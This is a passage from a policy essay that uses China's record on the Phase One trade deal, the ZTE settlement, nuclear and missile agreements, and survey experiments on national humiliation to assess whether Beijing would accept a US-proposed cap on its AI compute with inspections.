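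China mainly wanted lower tariffs, but the text did not include the American tariff cuts, so China could not easily use Article 7.4 to enforce them. The United States halved one set of tariffs and cancelled another it had planned, but it kept a 25% tariff on about $250 billion of Chinese goods. Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020), a law firm's guide, predicted that most of the tariffs would stay for the time being. A month after the signing, USTR (2020) announced that its new dispute office would monitor China's implementation.

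| | ZTE settlement, 2018 | American proposals, 2019 | Phase One, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Almost entirely ZTE | Mainly China | Both, but mainly China |
| Who checks | A coordinator BIS selects | Independent organisations, every quarter | Each government, from its own capital |
| Who decides on a breach | BIS | The United States | Whichever government complains |
| Penalty | $400 million and a ten-year ban | Tariffs | Suspended obligations or a proportionate measure |
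| Retaliation | None | None by China | None against a good-faith measure |
| Way out | The end of ten years | Not reported | 60 days' notice by either side |

Chinese state media nevertheless presented Phase One as balanced, and Beijing continued to defend it. The State Council Information Office said in *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China had "scrupulously" honoured the agreement and that Washington had repeatedly violated it. Beijing would be unlikely to boast of honouring Phase One if it regarded the agreement as a humiliation.

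Article 7.4 may also have mattered less in practice than the argument about it suggested. The IELP Blog doubted that it added much, since Trump had already imposed tariffs without such a clause and China would probably respond as it had before. Events have mostly supported this. China fell well short of its purchase targets, which the 2025 white paper attributes partly to the pandemic and to American problems such as Boeing's low output. Washington doesn't appear to have used Article 7.4 to punish the shortfall. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, he cited other reasons, including the fentanyl trade, and China retaliated.

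### The price of dignity

Zhang uses contract theory, the branch of economics that studies why no written agreement can cover everything, to explain why such terms are so hard to agree on. She counts the loss of dignity that one party may suffer by signing as one of the drawbacks of writing a detailed contract. She thinks the American negotiators overestimated what strict terms would achieve and ignored the harm they would do to China's leaders at home.

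Part of her argument rests on self-serving bias, the tendency to think that whatever benefits you is also fair. Bargaining experiments have found that this bias can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. People may also reject an acceptable offer if they think the other side is trying to exploit them. Many Chinese people believe that their country deserves to recover its former standing, while many Americans believe that they have already given China too much. American officials can therefore see a strict enforcement clause as ordinary prudence when Chinese officials see it as an attempt to contain their country.

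Zhang also thinks a lopsided text would remind people of the century of humiliation and could even threaten the party's hold on power. Her best evidence is the form China's concessions have taken. In the 1990s China made large concessions on intellectual property but avoided formal treaties. The 1995 agreement was an exchange of letters, with most of the Chinese promises in an annex, because a second memorandum would have suggested that China had failed to carry out the first. In April 2019, while the talks were still going on, the legislature strengthened the laws on trade secrets and trademarks, which allowed China to satisfy some American demands without listing them in an agreement.

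She advises American negotiators to get as many concessions as they can before the signing and to make the agreement look less formal and less rigid.

How well does this fit what happened in January 2020? China did accept a long public text with a penalty clause that prohibited retaliation. Liu He signed it at a White House ceremony, which was hardly a discreet exchange of letters. He kept his post until 2023, despite the comparisons with Li Hongzhang. No serious unrest followed, although Covid soon took over the news, so it's hard to know how the public would otherwise have reacted. If anyone thought that dignity would prevent China from signing terms like these, they were wrong. (Zhang herself declined to predict the outcome.)

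Her argument better explains what the Americans had to concede. They dropped the quarterly reviews by outsiders and gave both sides the right to impose penalties. They also let each government decide how to carry out the intellectual property chapter within its own legal system, which resolved much of the dispute over the legislature. These concessions were fairly minor for Washington, and they removed the features that Chinese officials and academics had found most insulting.

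But China also had ordinary reasons to want these terms. The right to impose penalties would be useful if the United States broke its own promises, and the right to leave after 60 days would be more useful still. The threat of further tariffs gave Beijing a reason to settle, and Trump wanted a deal before the 2020 election. We can't tell from one agreement how much of the result came from concern for dignity and how much from bargaining power. Like Deng in 1982, Chinese negotiators could also gain by claiming that their public would tolerate less humiliation than it really would.

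Most plausibly, China's concern for its dignity made it harder to win over to a one-sided deal but didn't rule one out, and China was willing to accept wording that respected its dignity as part of what it got in return. Some Chinese jurists of the 1920s would have judged the deal more harshly. Zhou Gengsheng complained that the Belgian treaty's equal terms hid an unequal relationship, and his complaint would apply quite well to Phase One.

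### Inspectors in Chinese data centres

The ZTE case suggests that Washington could get American monitors into Chinese data centres without a treaty, by making them a condition of buying chips. A Chinese cloud company that wanted H200s would agree to admit a compliance team, and one that objected could buy from Huawei. Beijing would sign nothing, so no official could be accused of signing away the country, but the government could still forbid companies to take part.

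This would not be enough to verify the base deal. ZTE gave in because it needed American parts, but a data centre full of Huawei chips does not depend on the United States. Company-level monitors might watch the 5 units that the United States supplied, but China promises to stay below a total of 15 units from all sources. To check that total, inspectors would also need access to sites whose operators never bought American chips.

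State secrets would also be a bigger problem for inspectors counting chips than they were for ZTE's coordinator. The coordinator was mostly looking for illegal exports, which leave invoices and shipping records. Chip inspectors would want to see military and intelligence facilities, where a government that was cheating would have good reason to put chips. A state-secrets exemption like ZTE's would let China keep inspectors out of those buildings.

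Wang Yiwei objected to a supervision team partly because he resented the suggestion that China was a criminal. That complaint would be weaker if Chinese inspectors also visited data centres in Virginia or Texas. He also said that supervision was aimed at Chinese sovereignty, and some officials would say the same even if inspections were mutual.

The Phase One agreement is a poor precedent for inspection because it included no inspections. Either government could ask the other for information and expect an answer within 15 working days, but neither had to hand over anything confidential. That was tolerable for a trade deal, since customs statistics record soybean sales and governments publish their laws, but nobody publishes the number of chips in a particular building.

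Article 7.4 is a more useful model for penalties. Suppose the base deal contained a similar clause and the United States believed it had found a sixteenth unit. It would complain in private, spend a few months in meetings, and then hold back some chip licences. China would have to tolerate this or leave with 60 days' notice. That free exit, which the old treaties lacked, would make the deal easier for China to defend at home. American negotiators would like the clause much less, because China could leave after the first deliveries and keep the chips without being bound by the cap.

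## Arms control terms China rejected and terms it accepted

China's record on weapons agreements is a closer guide to how it might treat a compute cap than the Phase One trade deal, which mostly concerned money, because China and the United States both regard compute as a source of military power. China denounced the two main nuclear treaties of the 1960s but later joined one of them. It also made several promises about missile exports in return for American concessions, which is the closest thing to the base deal that China has agreed to.

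### The test ban of 1963

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Any country could join, and the same ban applied to every member. But members could still test underground, which the three founders knew how to do.

China didn't yet have a nuclear bomb. It exploded its first in October 1964 and carried out seven more tests before its first underground one in September 1969, according to Liu's list in *The People's Republic of China as a Nuclear Power*. The treaty would have barred China from all eight tests if it had joined, including the test of its first full hydrogen bomb. The treaty was formally equal, but its effects were very unequal. Zhou Gengsheng made the same complaint about the Belgian treaty of 1928.

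China was also angry with the Soviet Union. It said the Soviets had promised in 1957 to help it build a nuclear bomb and had broken the promise two years later. Chinese officials warned the Soviet government that it had no right to promise that China would not make nuclear weapons.

The Chinese government attacked the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 31 July 1963 and repeated its charges in 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test. In the 1964 statement, which Fordham University reprints, Beijing called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It accused the three founders of trying to keep nuclear weapons to themselves while restraining countries that wanted peace.

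As an alternative, Premier Zhou Enlai wrote to the world's heads of government proposing that all countries, "both nuclear and non-nuclear", give up nuclear weapons completely, according to Peking Review (1963). The first steps would include closing all foreign military bases and ending all tests, including underground ones, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. The proposal placed little constraint on Beijing, since the United States was never going to close its bases, and China kept building its bomb in the meantime. But China's later proposals on AI took the same form, combining one rule for all countries with an attack on monopoly.

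The passages quoted above don't contain the phrase "unequal treaty", although Beijing was calling its border treaties with Russia unequal at about the same time. The simplest explanation is that China had not signed the test ban. Chinese newspapers published a great deal about the ban, so the phrase may have appeared somewhere, but the government's main charges were fraud and monopoly.

China never joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. It stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1980, once it no longer needed such tests, and announced in 1986 that it would not resume them. Beijing thus accepted the treaty's main restriction by its own decision, 23 years after the treaty was signed.

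### Two classes of country

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 explicitly sets unequal terms for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 and countries that had not. Members in the second group promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let international inspectors check their nuclear material. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

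Beijing attacked this plan before the text was finished. In December 1966, after its fifth nuclear test, it called the year's explosions "a heavy blow to the plot" of the United States and the Soviet Union, which it accused of "a vain attempt to enforce their nuclear monopoly". Liu quotes several similar statements from 1966 to 1969. In the quoted passages, Beijing talks about monopoly, blackmail, schemes and plots, and again doesn't mention unequal treaties.

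China tested its first bomb a little over two years before the cutoff in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it qualified as a nuclear-weapon state. When it joined in March 1992, it did not have to give up any warheads. It could also choose which civilian nuclear sites to open to inspectors, which countries without nuclear weapons cannot do under the treaty.

Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, links China's decision to join the treaty to its rising international status after the Cold War, when arms control became an important way for it to deal with other major powers. China also had more immediate reasons to join. Western governments had shunned it after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and France announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside the treaty.

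India has always refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it calls discriminatory. It had not tested a nuclear device by the treaty's 1967 cut-off date, so it could join only by promising not to have nuclear weapons. This comparison alone can't show that the treaty's terms decided China's choice, because India also had a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour in China. But it's hard to imagine China joining in 1992 if the cut-off date had been three years earlier, before its first test.

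China now defends the treaty. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls it the "cornerstone" of the international system for controlling nuclear weapons. Beijing also objects when others blur the line between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) condemns American and British plans to supply Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, with submarine reactors and weapons-grade uranium.

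China will evidently accept a treaty that ranks countries if China is near the top. The base deal would instead put the United States in the favoured class and China in the other. A Chinese diplomat could cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent only if China joined the United States in restricting everyone else's compute, which would be hard to reconcile with China's promises to developing countries.

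### Inspectors and a complete test ban

China has accepted restrictions when the same ones applied to every country. In January 1993 it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons outright and allows inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague to visit military and industrial sites in member countries.

According to the 2025 white paper, China had received 701 of these inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member. Of these, 508 were at civilian factories. The government proudly cites these numbers as evidence that China keeps its promises, so it does not always see foreign inspectors on Chinese soil as an insult. These inspectors work for an organisation China belongs to and also inspect American plants, whereas those in the base deal would visit only China.

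A chemical factory is also less sensitive than a data centre used by the army, and China says it has no chemical weapons to hide. China's acceptance of the Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore better evidence that it can tolerate the appearance of foreign inspection than that it would open its most secret buildings.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further than the ban China had rejected in 1963, since it also prohibited underground tests. Every member has the same obligation, but the United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45. China signed even though the treaty would make that difference in experience permanent.

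China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, after finishing the tests it wanted. On 30 July that year, Beijing announced that it was suspending testing and noted that it had built an effective nuclear force over more than thirty years, according to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but China hosts monitoring stations in several cities, and the white paper says that it has always honoured its moratorium. Washington now alleges that China has resumed testing, and officials from the two countries met quietly during 2026 to discuss this, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

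China accepted the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which froze an American lead, when it thought its own nuclear capability was sufficient. This suggests that China might not reject every agreement that preserves an American lead. In computing, however, Chinese companies still want much more power than they have.

### Missile promises and satellite launches

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a group of governments that have agreed since 1987 to restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A missile with that capacity is roughly the smallest useful for delivering a nuclear weapon. The regime's guidelines are voluntary, and China had no part in writing them.

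In 1991 Washington found that China had helped Pakistan acquire missiles. American officials punished the Chinese organisations involved under American law, partly by refusing licences for American satellites. China earned money by launching such satellites on its rockets, so Washington could offer licences in return for concessions. The two governments then made much the same bargain three times.

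| Date | What China promised | What the United States did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | To follow the regime's guidelines | Lifted the 1991 sanctions | New sanctions in 1993, again over Pakistan |
| October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of the regime's range and payload | Lifted the 1993 sanctions | More reports of missile aid to Pakistan |
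| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons | Waived sanctions for past transfers and resumed satellite licensing | New sanctions in September 2001 |

The wording became more precise because the earlier promises had left room for argument. A missile's range depends on its load, so an exporter could advertise a model with a range of 280 kilometres that would fly much further with a lighter warhead. The "inherently capable" language of 1994 dealt with this by basing the restriction on what a missile could do, whatever range its seller advertised. In 1998 China also agreed not to transfer whole missile systems to other countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That agreement did not cover components or know-how.

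The agreement of 2000 dealt with both, and American officials spent months negotiating it. Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, reports that Presidents Clinton and Jiang approved it at the Asia-Pacific summit in Brunei. The two governments then made separate announcements instead of signing a treaty. On 21 November a Foreign Ministry spokesperson in Beijing issued a statement of Chinese policy. Less than an hour later, a State Department spokesman in Washington announced that, because of the Chinese promise, the United States would resume reviewing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets.

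China's statement used the Missile Technology Control Regime's figures of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres without mentioning the regime or attributing the figures to anyone. It said only that China would "take into account the relevant practices of other countries". China also promised to publish "at an early date" a list of items that would need an export licence, and to treat even unlisted items with "special scrutiny and caution".

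Reporters asked why China didn't join the regime whose rules it was copying. Zhang Yuanyuan, a spokesman at the Chinese embassy, answered that Beijing saw no "rush" to join and pointed out that other countries had drawn up the regime without China. He was much more positive about the bargain itself, which he said had "removed one of the sore points in the relationship". Washington had wanted China to join and had offered to allow more satellite launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a briefing for the US Congress. Jiang had said in 1998 that China would "actively consider" joining.

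(China did apply in 2004. The existing members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it.)

Beijing kept these promises only in part. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* found that the transfers of the 1990s had broken Chinese pledges and American law but no treaty, since the guidelines weren't one. The CIA reported that Chinese help for Pakistan's ballistic missiles had increased in the first half of 1999. Less than ten months after the third bargain, the United States concluded that a Chinese company had again supplied missile technology to Pakistan. It imposed new sanctions on 1 September 2001 and stopped satellite exports, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

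China promised to publish its export list at an early date but took 21 months to do so. American intelligence still considered China a "key supplier" of weapons technology after that, as the Congressional Research Service (2003) noted. But the promises had some effect. China built a licensing system, which it had not had before, and sales of complete missiles became rare. The most serious complaints were increasingly about parts, materials and advice.

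This is the best precedent for the base deal. China limited its conduct in return for access to American business. The United States made no matching promise about its own missile exports, although it already followed the same guidelines. It also put considerable pressure on China by backing its demand with sanctions. Chinese diplomats complained that others had written the rules, but they accepted the bargain and said they were pleased with it.

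China's statement differs from the base deal in ways that made it easier for China to accept. China promised to restrict what it sold to others but remained free to build as many missiles as it liked for its own army. No American inspector went to China. Because Beijing had issued the statement itself, it could change its policy without withdrawing from an agreement.

Those same features helped make the promises unreliable. American officials had to discover violations through intelligence, decide whether a part was covered, and then cancel the benefits. That was tolerable for missile exports, because shipments to Pakistan left traces abroad. It would be a poor way to tell whether there were 15 or 20 units of compute inside China. If negotiators modeled a compute cap on the missile pledges, as a self-declared limit, they would need a better way to check compliance.

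### "Happy to participate the next day"

Since 2019 Donald Trump has wanted China to join nuclear arms talks that the United States and Russia used to hold by themselves. China's best-known answer came on 8 July 2020, when Fu Cong, head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said China would "be happy to participate the next day" if the United States was ready to come down to China's level. He added that "we know that's not going to happen" (CNN, 2020). China then had about 320 warheads by one estimate (CNN, 2020), and Fu put the American arsenal at roughly 20 times the size of China's (Malay Mail, 2020).

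Fu was speaking rhetorically, since the United States was not about to scrap 19 of every 20 warheads. When the State Department responded by welcoming China's willingness to talk, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the proposal for three-way negotiations a political trick (Huang, 2020, *US 'trilateral negotiations' a 'political trick'*). Fu called it a "ploy" that would give Washington an excuse to abandon New START, its last nuclear treaty with Russia (China Daily, 2020).

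China had strong military reasons for refusing a three-way treaty with the United States and Russia. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang (2019) pointed out that China kept its missiles off alert, so it had almost no active warheads under the treaty's counting rules. He also cites an American analyst's view that a three-way treaty would mean either deep American cuts or large Chinese increases. An equal ceiling would not have constrained China at the time and would have given it official permission to build more warheads.

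Inspection was a bigger problem because a country with 300 warheads has to worry that an enemy could find and destroy most of them in a surprise attack, and keeping their location secret offers some protection. A country with 5,000 warheads has less to fear from having them counted. The 2025 white paper says that openness about nuclear weapons should be voluntary and take account of each country's security, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present. This position suits the Chinese government because it doesn't want to give numbers.

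The same difficulty would arise with compute, though probably in a milder form. Inspectors who learned where China kept its largest data centres would also know which sites to bomb or hack. But big data centres are already hard to hide from satellites, and China wouldn't lose its ability to deter an attack if inspectors counted its chips.

New START expired in February 2026. Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its limits while the United States and Russia worked out a replacement, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian expressed regret that the treaty had lapsed, but said that China's forces were "by no means on the same level" as those of the United States and Russia and that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" (CCTV+'s *China-FM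 Briefing/Russia/USA/Nuclear Treaty*, 2026). His colleague Mao Ning had used stronger words three months earlier, calling the demand that China join such talks "unfair, unreasonable, and unfeasible" (CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Arms Talk*, 2025). She gave nearly the same answer on 16 October 2026, according to Phoenix News (2026).

By then the American advantage over China in warheads had fallen from around 20 to 1, by Fu's estimate, to about 8 to 1. Vesti (2026), an Azerbaijani news site, cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. Waiting had improved China's position, and each further year of building would improve it again. Chinese officials might reason the same way about compute if they expected Huawei to catch up.

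### Three presidents in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met together for the first time and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) do not limit anyone's weapons. The three governments repeated their 2022 statement with Britain and France that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

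China had some reason to like the format. It hosted the meeting and Xi chaired it, so it was hard to portray China as obeying a summons from Washington. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that Xi described the three countries as major powers with "special responsibilities" and called for mutual respect.

That morning Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese said they would stop building if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". Trump's accounts of private conversations aren't always reliable, and no Chinese official appears to have confirmed this one. If this one is accurate, Beijing is asking for much less than Fu did, because a cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 3,042 warheads to China's 620, still nearly five times as many.

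Xi's published remarks also left out China's usual demand that the two largest nuclear powers make deep cuts before it joins any talks. The Arms Control Association pointed this out. The omission could mean that China has become more flexible, or only that a host didn't want to spoil the occasion. Just a month earlier, the Foreign Ministry had repeated that the United States must fulfil its "special" responsibility.

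China might accept a compute deal that preserves a lasting American lead if the United States gave up something visible in return. The base deal includes no such sacrifice.

### The white paper of November 2025

China's arms control white paper sets out the principles behind these positions. It doesn't call any current agreement an unequal treaty. It discusses discrimination, double standards and "hegemonism", and usually refers to the United States as "a certain country".

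On nuclear weapons, China says that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions" that others can verify. It says all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The paper gives no number or ratio that would meet this test, so Beijing can decide for itself when conditions are ripe. China supports a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for bombs, as long as the treaty is multilateral, "nondiscriminatory" and internationally verifiable, and all the important countries take part.

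The passages on technology apply more directly to chips. The government accuses a handful of countries of cutting supply chains and restricting developing countries' peaceful use of science "in the name of nonproliferation". It says rules written by "certain country blocs" can't replace universally accepted ones and must not serve as an excuse for "sanctioning and suppressing other nations". China has also made this argument at the United Nations, where the General Assembly first adopted its resolution on a right to peaceful technology in 2021.

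Beijing would find it hard to reconcile the base deal, which two governments would write outside the United Nations, with this document. Developing countries that had supported its resolution might reasonably ask whether China still supported the right to peaceful technology.

Still, governments publish principles partly to improve their bargaining position, and they make exceptions when offered enough in return. China called for fair and universal rules throughout the 1990s, when it traded promises about missiles for satellite launches. The white paper is also fairly mild about the missile regime, which wrote its rules without China and then refused to let it join. It says that China "maintains contacts" with the regime and wants such groups to stay technical and not interfere with normal trade.

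### Conditions that went with acceptance

| Terms | Who had duties | Who gained most | Who checked | How Beijing presented them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Every member | Countries that could test underground | Each member, from outside | A fraud to protect a monopoly | China never signed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mostly countries without the bomb | The five recognised nuclear powers | International inspectors, mainly in countries without the bomb | First a plot, later a cornerstone | China joined in 1992 |
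| Missile pledges, 1992–2000 | China, under guidelines that others also followed | China gained launch business, the US some restraint | American intelligence | China's own policy | China kept them in part |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Every member | Members generally | International inspectors | Proof of good conduct | 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024 |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | Every member | Countries that had tested most | International monitoring stations | A step towards disarmament | China signed but hasn't ratified |
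| Three-way nuclear talks, since 2019 | Never settled | Disputed | Never settled | Unfair, and a ploy | China refused, then agreed to a dialogue without limits |

China accepted unequal effects in at least three of these cases, so inequality alone doesn't explain its refusals. None of the terms it accepted capped an important capability that it was still building up. It kept its warheads under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, kept its own missiles under the export pledges, and stopped nuclear tests once it had a force it considered effective. By contrast, the 1963 test ban would have interrupted its first bomb programme, and nuclear talks might now stop it at 620 warheads. The base deal resembles those two because China is still expanding its compute.

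How China was monitored may also have mattered. It admitted inspectors from international bodies and tolerated outside monitoring by American intelligence, but in none of these cases did it let American officials inspect its weapons sites. The terms it accepted also generally either applied to every country or took the form of China's own statement. The exception is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes five countries, including China, as nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

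Six cases can't prove a rule, especially when whoever chose them already knew the outcomes. A rival explanation, that the details of the terms mattered less than how much China needed from the United States, fits the cases almost as well. All the acceptances date from 1992 to 2000, when China was recovering from its isolation after Tiananmen and badly wanted trade, technology and respectability. The refusals come from the 1960s, when it was a revolutionary outsider, and from recent years, when it has been strong enough to say no.

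The two explanations have different implications for an American negotiator. Better drafting could help if the terms mattered most. But if need mattered most, Washington's bargaining power would depend on how much China wanted American chips, and by late November 2026 China had ordered few of the H200s it could already buy.

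## The argument that China would refuse, premise by premise

Anyone who expects China to refuse the base deal because of its history is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The base deal bears the marks of an unequal treaty.
2. Beijing or its media would say so.
3. That would carry a political cost at home.
4. China's leaders could not manage the cost.
5. The cost would exceed the value of the chips.

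Therefore, China would refuse the deal, or sign it and then break it.

Each premise depends on the ones before it. If each of the five is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. But China might also refuse for reasons unrelated to its history, so a weak premise doesn't show that it would sign.

### How many of the marks the base deal has

| Mark | Does the base deal have it? | Main reason |
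|---|---|---|
| Threat | Partly | Washington would be offering relief from controls that it imposed itself |
| One-way duties | Mostly | Only China has a cap and inspections, though the United States has to license chips |
| Foreign powers on Chinese soil | Partly | Inspectors could enter and count, but couldn't tax, arrest or try anyone |
| Fixed lower rank | Yes | China stays at 15 units whatever the United States builds |
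| No free exit | Depends on the text | The terms don't mention withdrawal |

The fixed lower rank is the clearest of these. Even the Boxer Protocol's arms ban lasted only two years at a time, but the cap of 15 units has no end date.

Whether an American offer is a threat depends on what happens if China refuses. If Washington offers more chips than it sells today and otherwise leaves its rules alone, China can decline and be no worse off. If Washington says it will stop selling H200s unless China signs, refusing would leave China worse off, so the offer is a threat. The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes offers and threats harder to tell apart. An American offer to lift that rule in return for a cap would look generous compared with December, but Chinese negotiators would compare it with October, before the rule was in place.

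Inspectors would have far less power than the old consuls and garrisons. Chinese courts and police would keep their authority over the data centres and their staff. The inspectors would probably have something like diplomatic immunity, as chemical weapons inspectors do, and a hostile writer could easily, if unfairly, compare that with extraterritoriality.

If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, the law would favour the United States. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a country can't withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it has to give a year's notice.

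The Treaty of Nanjing became notorious even though it didn't clearly assign China a lower rank, so a treaty doesn't need all five marks to become notorious. Premise 1 is therefore true enough, mainly because of the ceiling.

### Export controls as the alternative

A defender of the deal could reply that American export controls already hold China back, so a cap that China accepted voluntarily and was compensated for would have to improve its position.

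It might, but only if China would otherwise have stayed below 15 units, because the cap, unlike the controls, counts Chinese-made chips. If Huawei learns to make better chips in larger numbers, the controls will constrain China less and the cap would constrain it more.

The old treaties also left China better off than refusing them would have. With British warships at Nanjing in August 1842, the emperor had more to lose from another attack than from signing, but nobody concludes from this that the treaty was equal. The weaker party's preference for signing doesn't settle whether a bargain is equal, because that also depends on who made refusing so unpleasant and whether they had any right to do so.

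On that point the American case is much stronger than the British one was. A country is normally entitled to decide whether to sell its own technology, whereas Britain had no right to bombard Chinese cities until they opened to trade. The American case is weakest for the remote-access rule, which restricts what companies in Malaysia or Singapore can do with machines they own. A deal that mostly offered relief from that rule would be easier to portray as extortion than one that offered new chips.

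### Who would make the charge

Premise 2 is weak as worded, because Chinese officials have reserved the exact phrase "unequal treaties" for treaties from before 1949. If they signed a cap on computing power, they would have good reason to praise it, as they did the Phase One trade deal.

Masterson (2020) gives a general reason to expect this in *National Humiliation and International Conflict*, a doctoral thesis with chapters on China and India. He argues that political groups spread stories of national humiliation when they can avoid responsibility for the event and link their opponents to it. The Communist Party can blame the Qing for the treaty of 1842 and the Nationalists for the commercial treaty of 1946, but it would have nobody else to blame for a treaty it signed itself.

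The charge would have to come from other people, such as nationalists online or rivals of the leader who signed. Some surely would make it, since nationalists compared Liu He to Li Hongzhang over a much less intrusive trade deal. So premise 2 is plausible if it refers to "some Chinese people" instead of "Beijing or its media". But the argument then depends more on premise 4, because the government can often silence these people.

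### Measuring the cost of giving way

Political scientists have tried to measure this harm with survey experiments. They randomly assign groups of people to read different versions of a story, then compare the groups' answers. If the groups are large enough, any difference in their answers should come from the version they read.

The most useful experiment for the base deal concerned the trade war. Yue (2021), in *Harnessing the Masses*, a thesis at Yale, surveyed 2,110 Chinese internet users in August 2018 and 1,398 in January 2019. About a thousand people took part both times. In August each person read one of four endings to the dispute:

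- China made concessions without having promised to stand firm.
- China promised to stand firm but then made concessions.
- China stood firm until American tariffs hit $200 billion of its goods, and then made concessions.
- China stood firm throughout, and the tariffs stayed.

Participants then rated the government's strategy from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). On average, they rated giving in after the tariffs 0.63 points lower than standing firm. By January, when real tariffs had been in place for months, the gap had shrunk to 0.40.

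Breaking a promise did not measurably lower approval of the government. Approval was slightly higher when the government had talked tough before conceding than when it had simply conceded, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This fits poorly with the standard theory of audience costs, which holds that the public punishes leaders for not doing what they said they would.

Yue also asked how tough China had looked and how the outcome would affect the economy, and used the answers to estimate why people preferred standing firm. The table shows how much each consideration raised or lowered approval of standing firm, compared with giving in after tariffs. "Hawks" are the half of the sample more hostile to the United States.

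| Group | Looking tough, August | The economy, August | Looking tough, January | The economy, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.47 | +0.01 | +0.48 | −0.20 |
| Hawks | +0.58 | +0.03 | +0.75 | −0.12 |
| Doves | +0.34 | 0.00 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

In August, hardly anyone held the economic cost of continuing the trade war against the government. By January, that cost had cancelled out the benefit of looking tough among doves, who were about equally satisfied with either course. Hawks still strongly preferred to continue. Separating the effects of economic cost and looking tough requires some strong statistical assumptions, but the shift over time also appears in more than 500,000 Weibo posts that Yue collected, where discussion moved towards the economy and a possible settlement. The published version, *External coercion and public support* (Yue, 2025), reaches the same main conclusions.

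Giving way to a threat seems particularly unpopular. For *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston ran an experiment in China in 2015 about a territorial dispute. They measured approval of a leader who simply made concessions, then compared it with approval for five ways of conceding. Approval was lower in only one case, when the leader backed down in response to American military threats. The drop was largest among nationalists and hawks.

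So an American president who wants China to sign should avoid boasting that pressure worked. But military threats are more alarming than export controls, and the trade experiment is the closer comparison for chips.

Neither experiment included the century of humiliation. Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao tested accounts of that history in 2023, in a study summarised in *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. They divided 1,890 urban internet users into four groups of 460 to 493. One group read a school textbook's heroic account of the Boxers, and another read a balanced account that included the Boxers' violence. A third read about the Chinese women's volleyball team winning Olympic gold, and the fourth read about interior design.

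The textbook passage raised readers' sense of national victimhood by 0.13 standard deviations compared with the interior design article, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The effect was 0.2 standard deviations among people without a college degree, and there was none among graduates. The passage also made readers more suspicious of foreign governments and more hawkish about the trade dispute and American sanctions on Huawei.

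The balanced account had no statistically significant effect on victimhood, according to a replication by Jinwen Wu, so the way the textbook told the story seems to have mattered more than the events. The volleyball article also made people somewhat more suspicious and hawkish, although its effects were smaller and less certain. National pride may therefore cause some of the effect we would otherwise attribute to humiliation.

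These effects are small, but one passage can't add much to what people have heard since primary school, so the study may underestimate the influence of the history as a whole. The sample was also unusually well educated. About 41% had some education beyond secondary school, compared with 7% of the wider population, and the less educated participants were the ones the passage affected.

Current American behaviour can have a similar effect without any reminder of history. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three experiments in China and finds that reminding people of American protectionism substantially reduced their support for free trade. People who heard about a chip deal in the same week as a new American sanction might like the deal less just because of the sanction.

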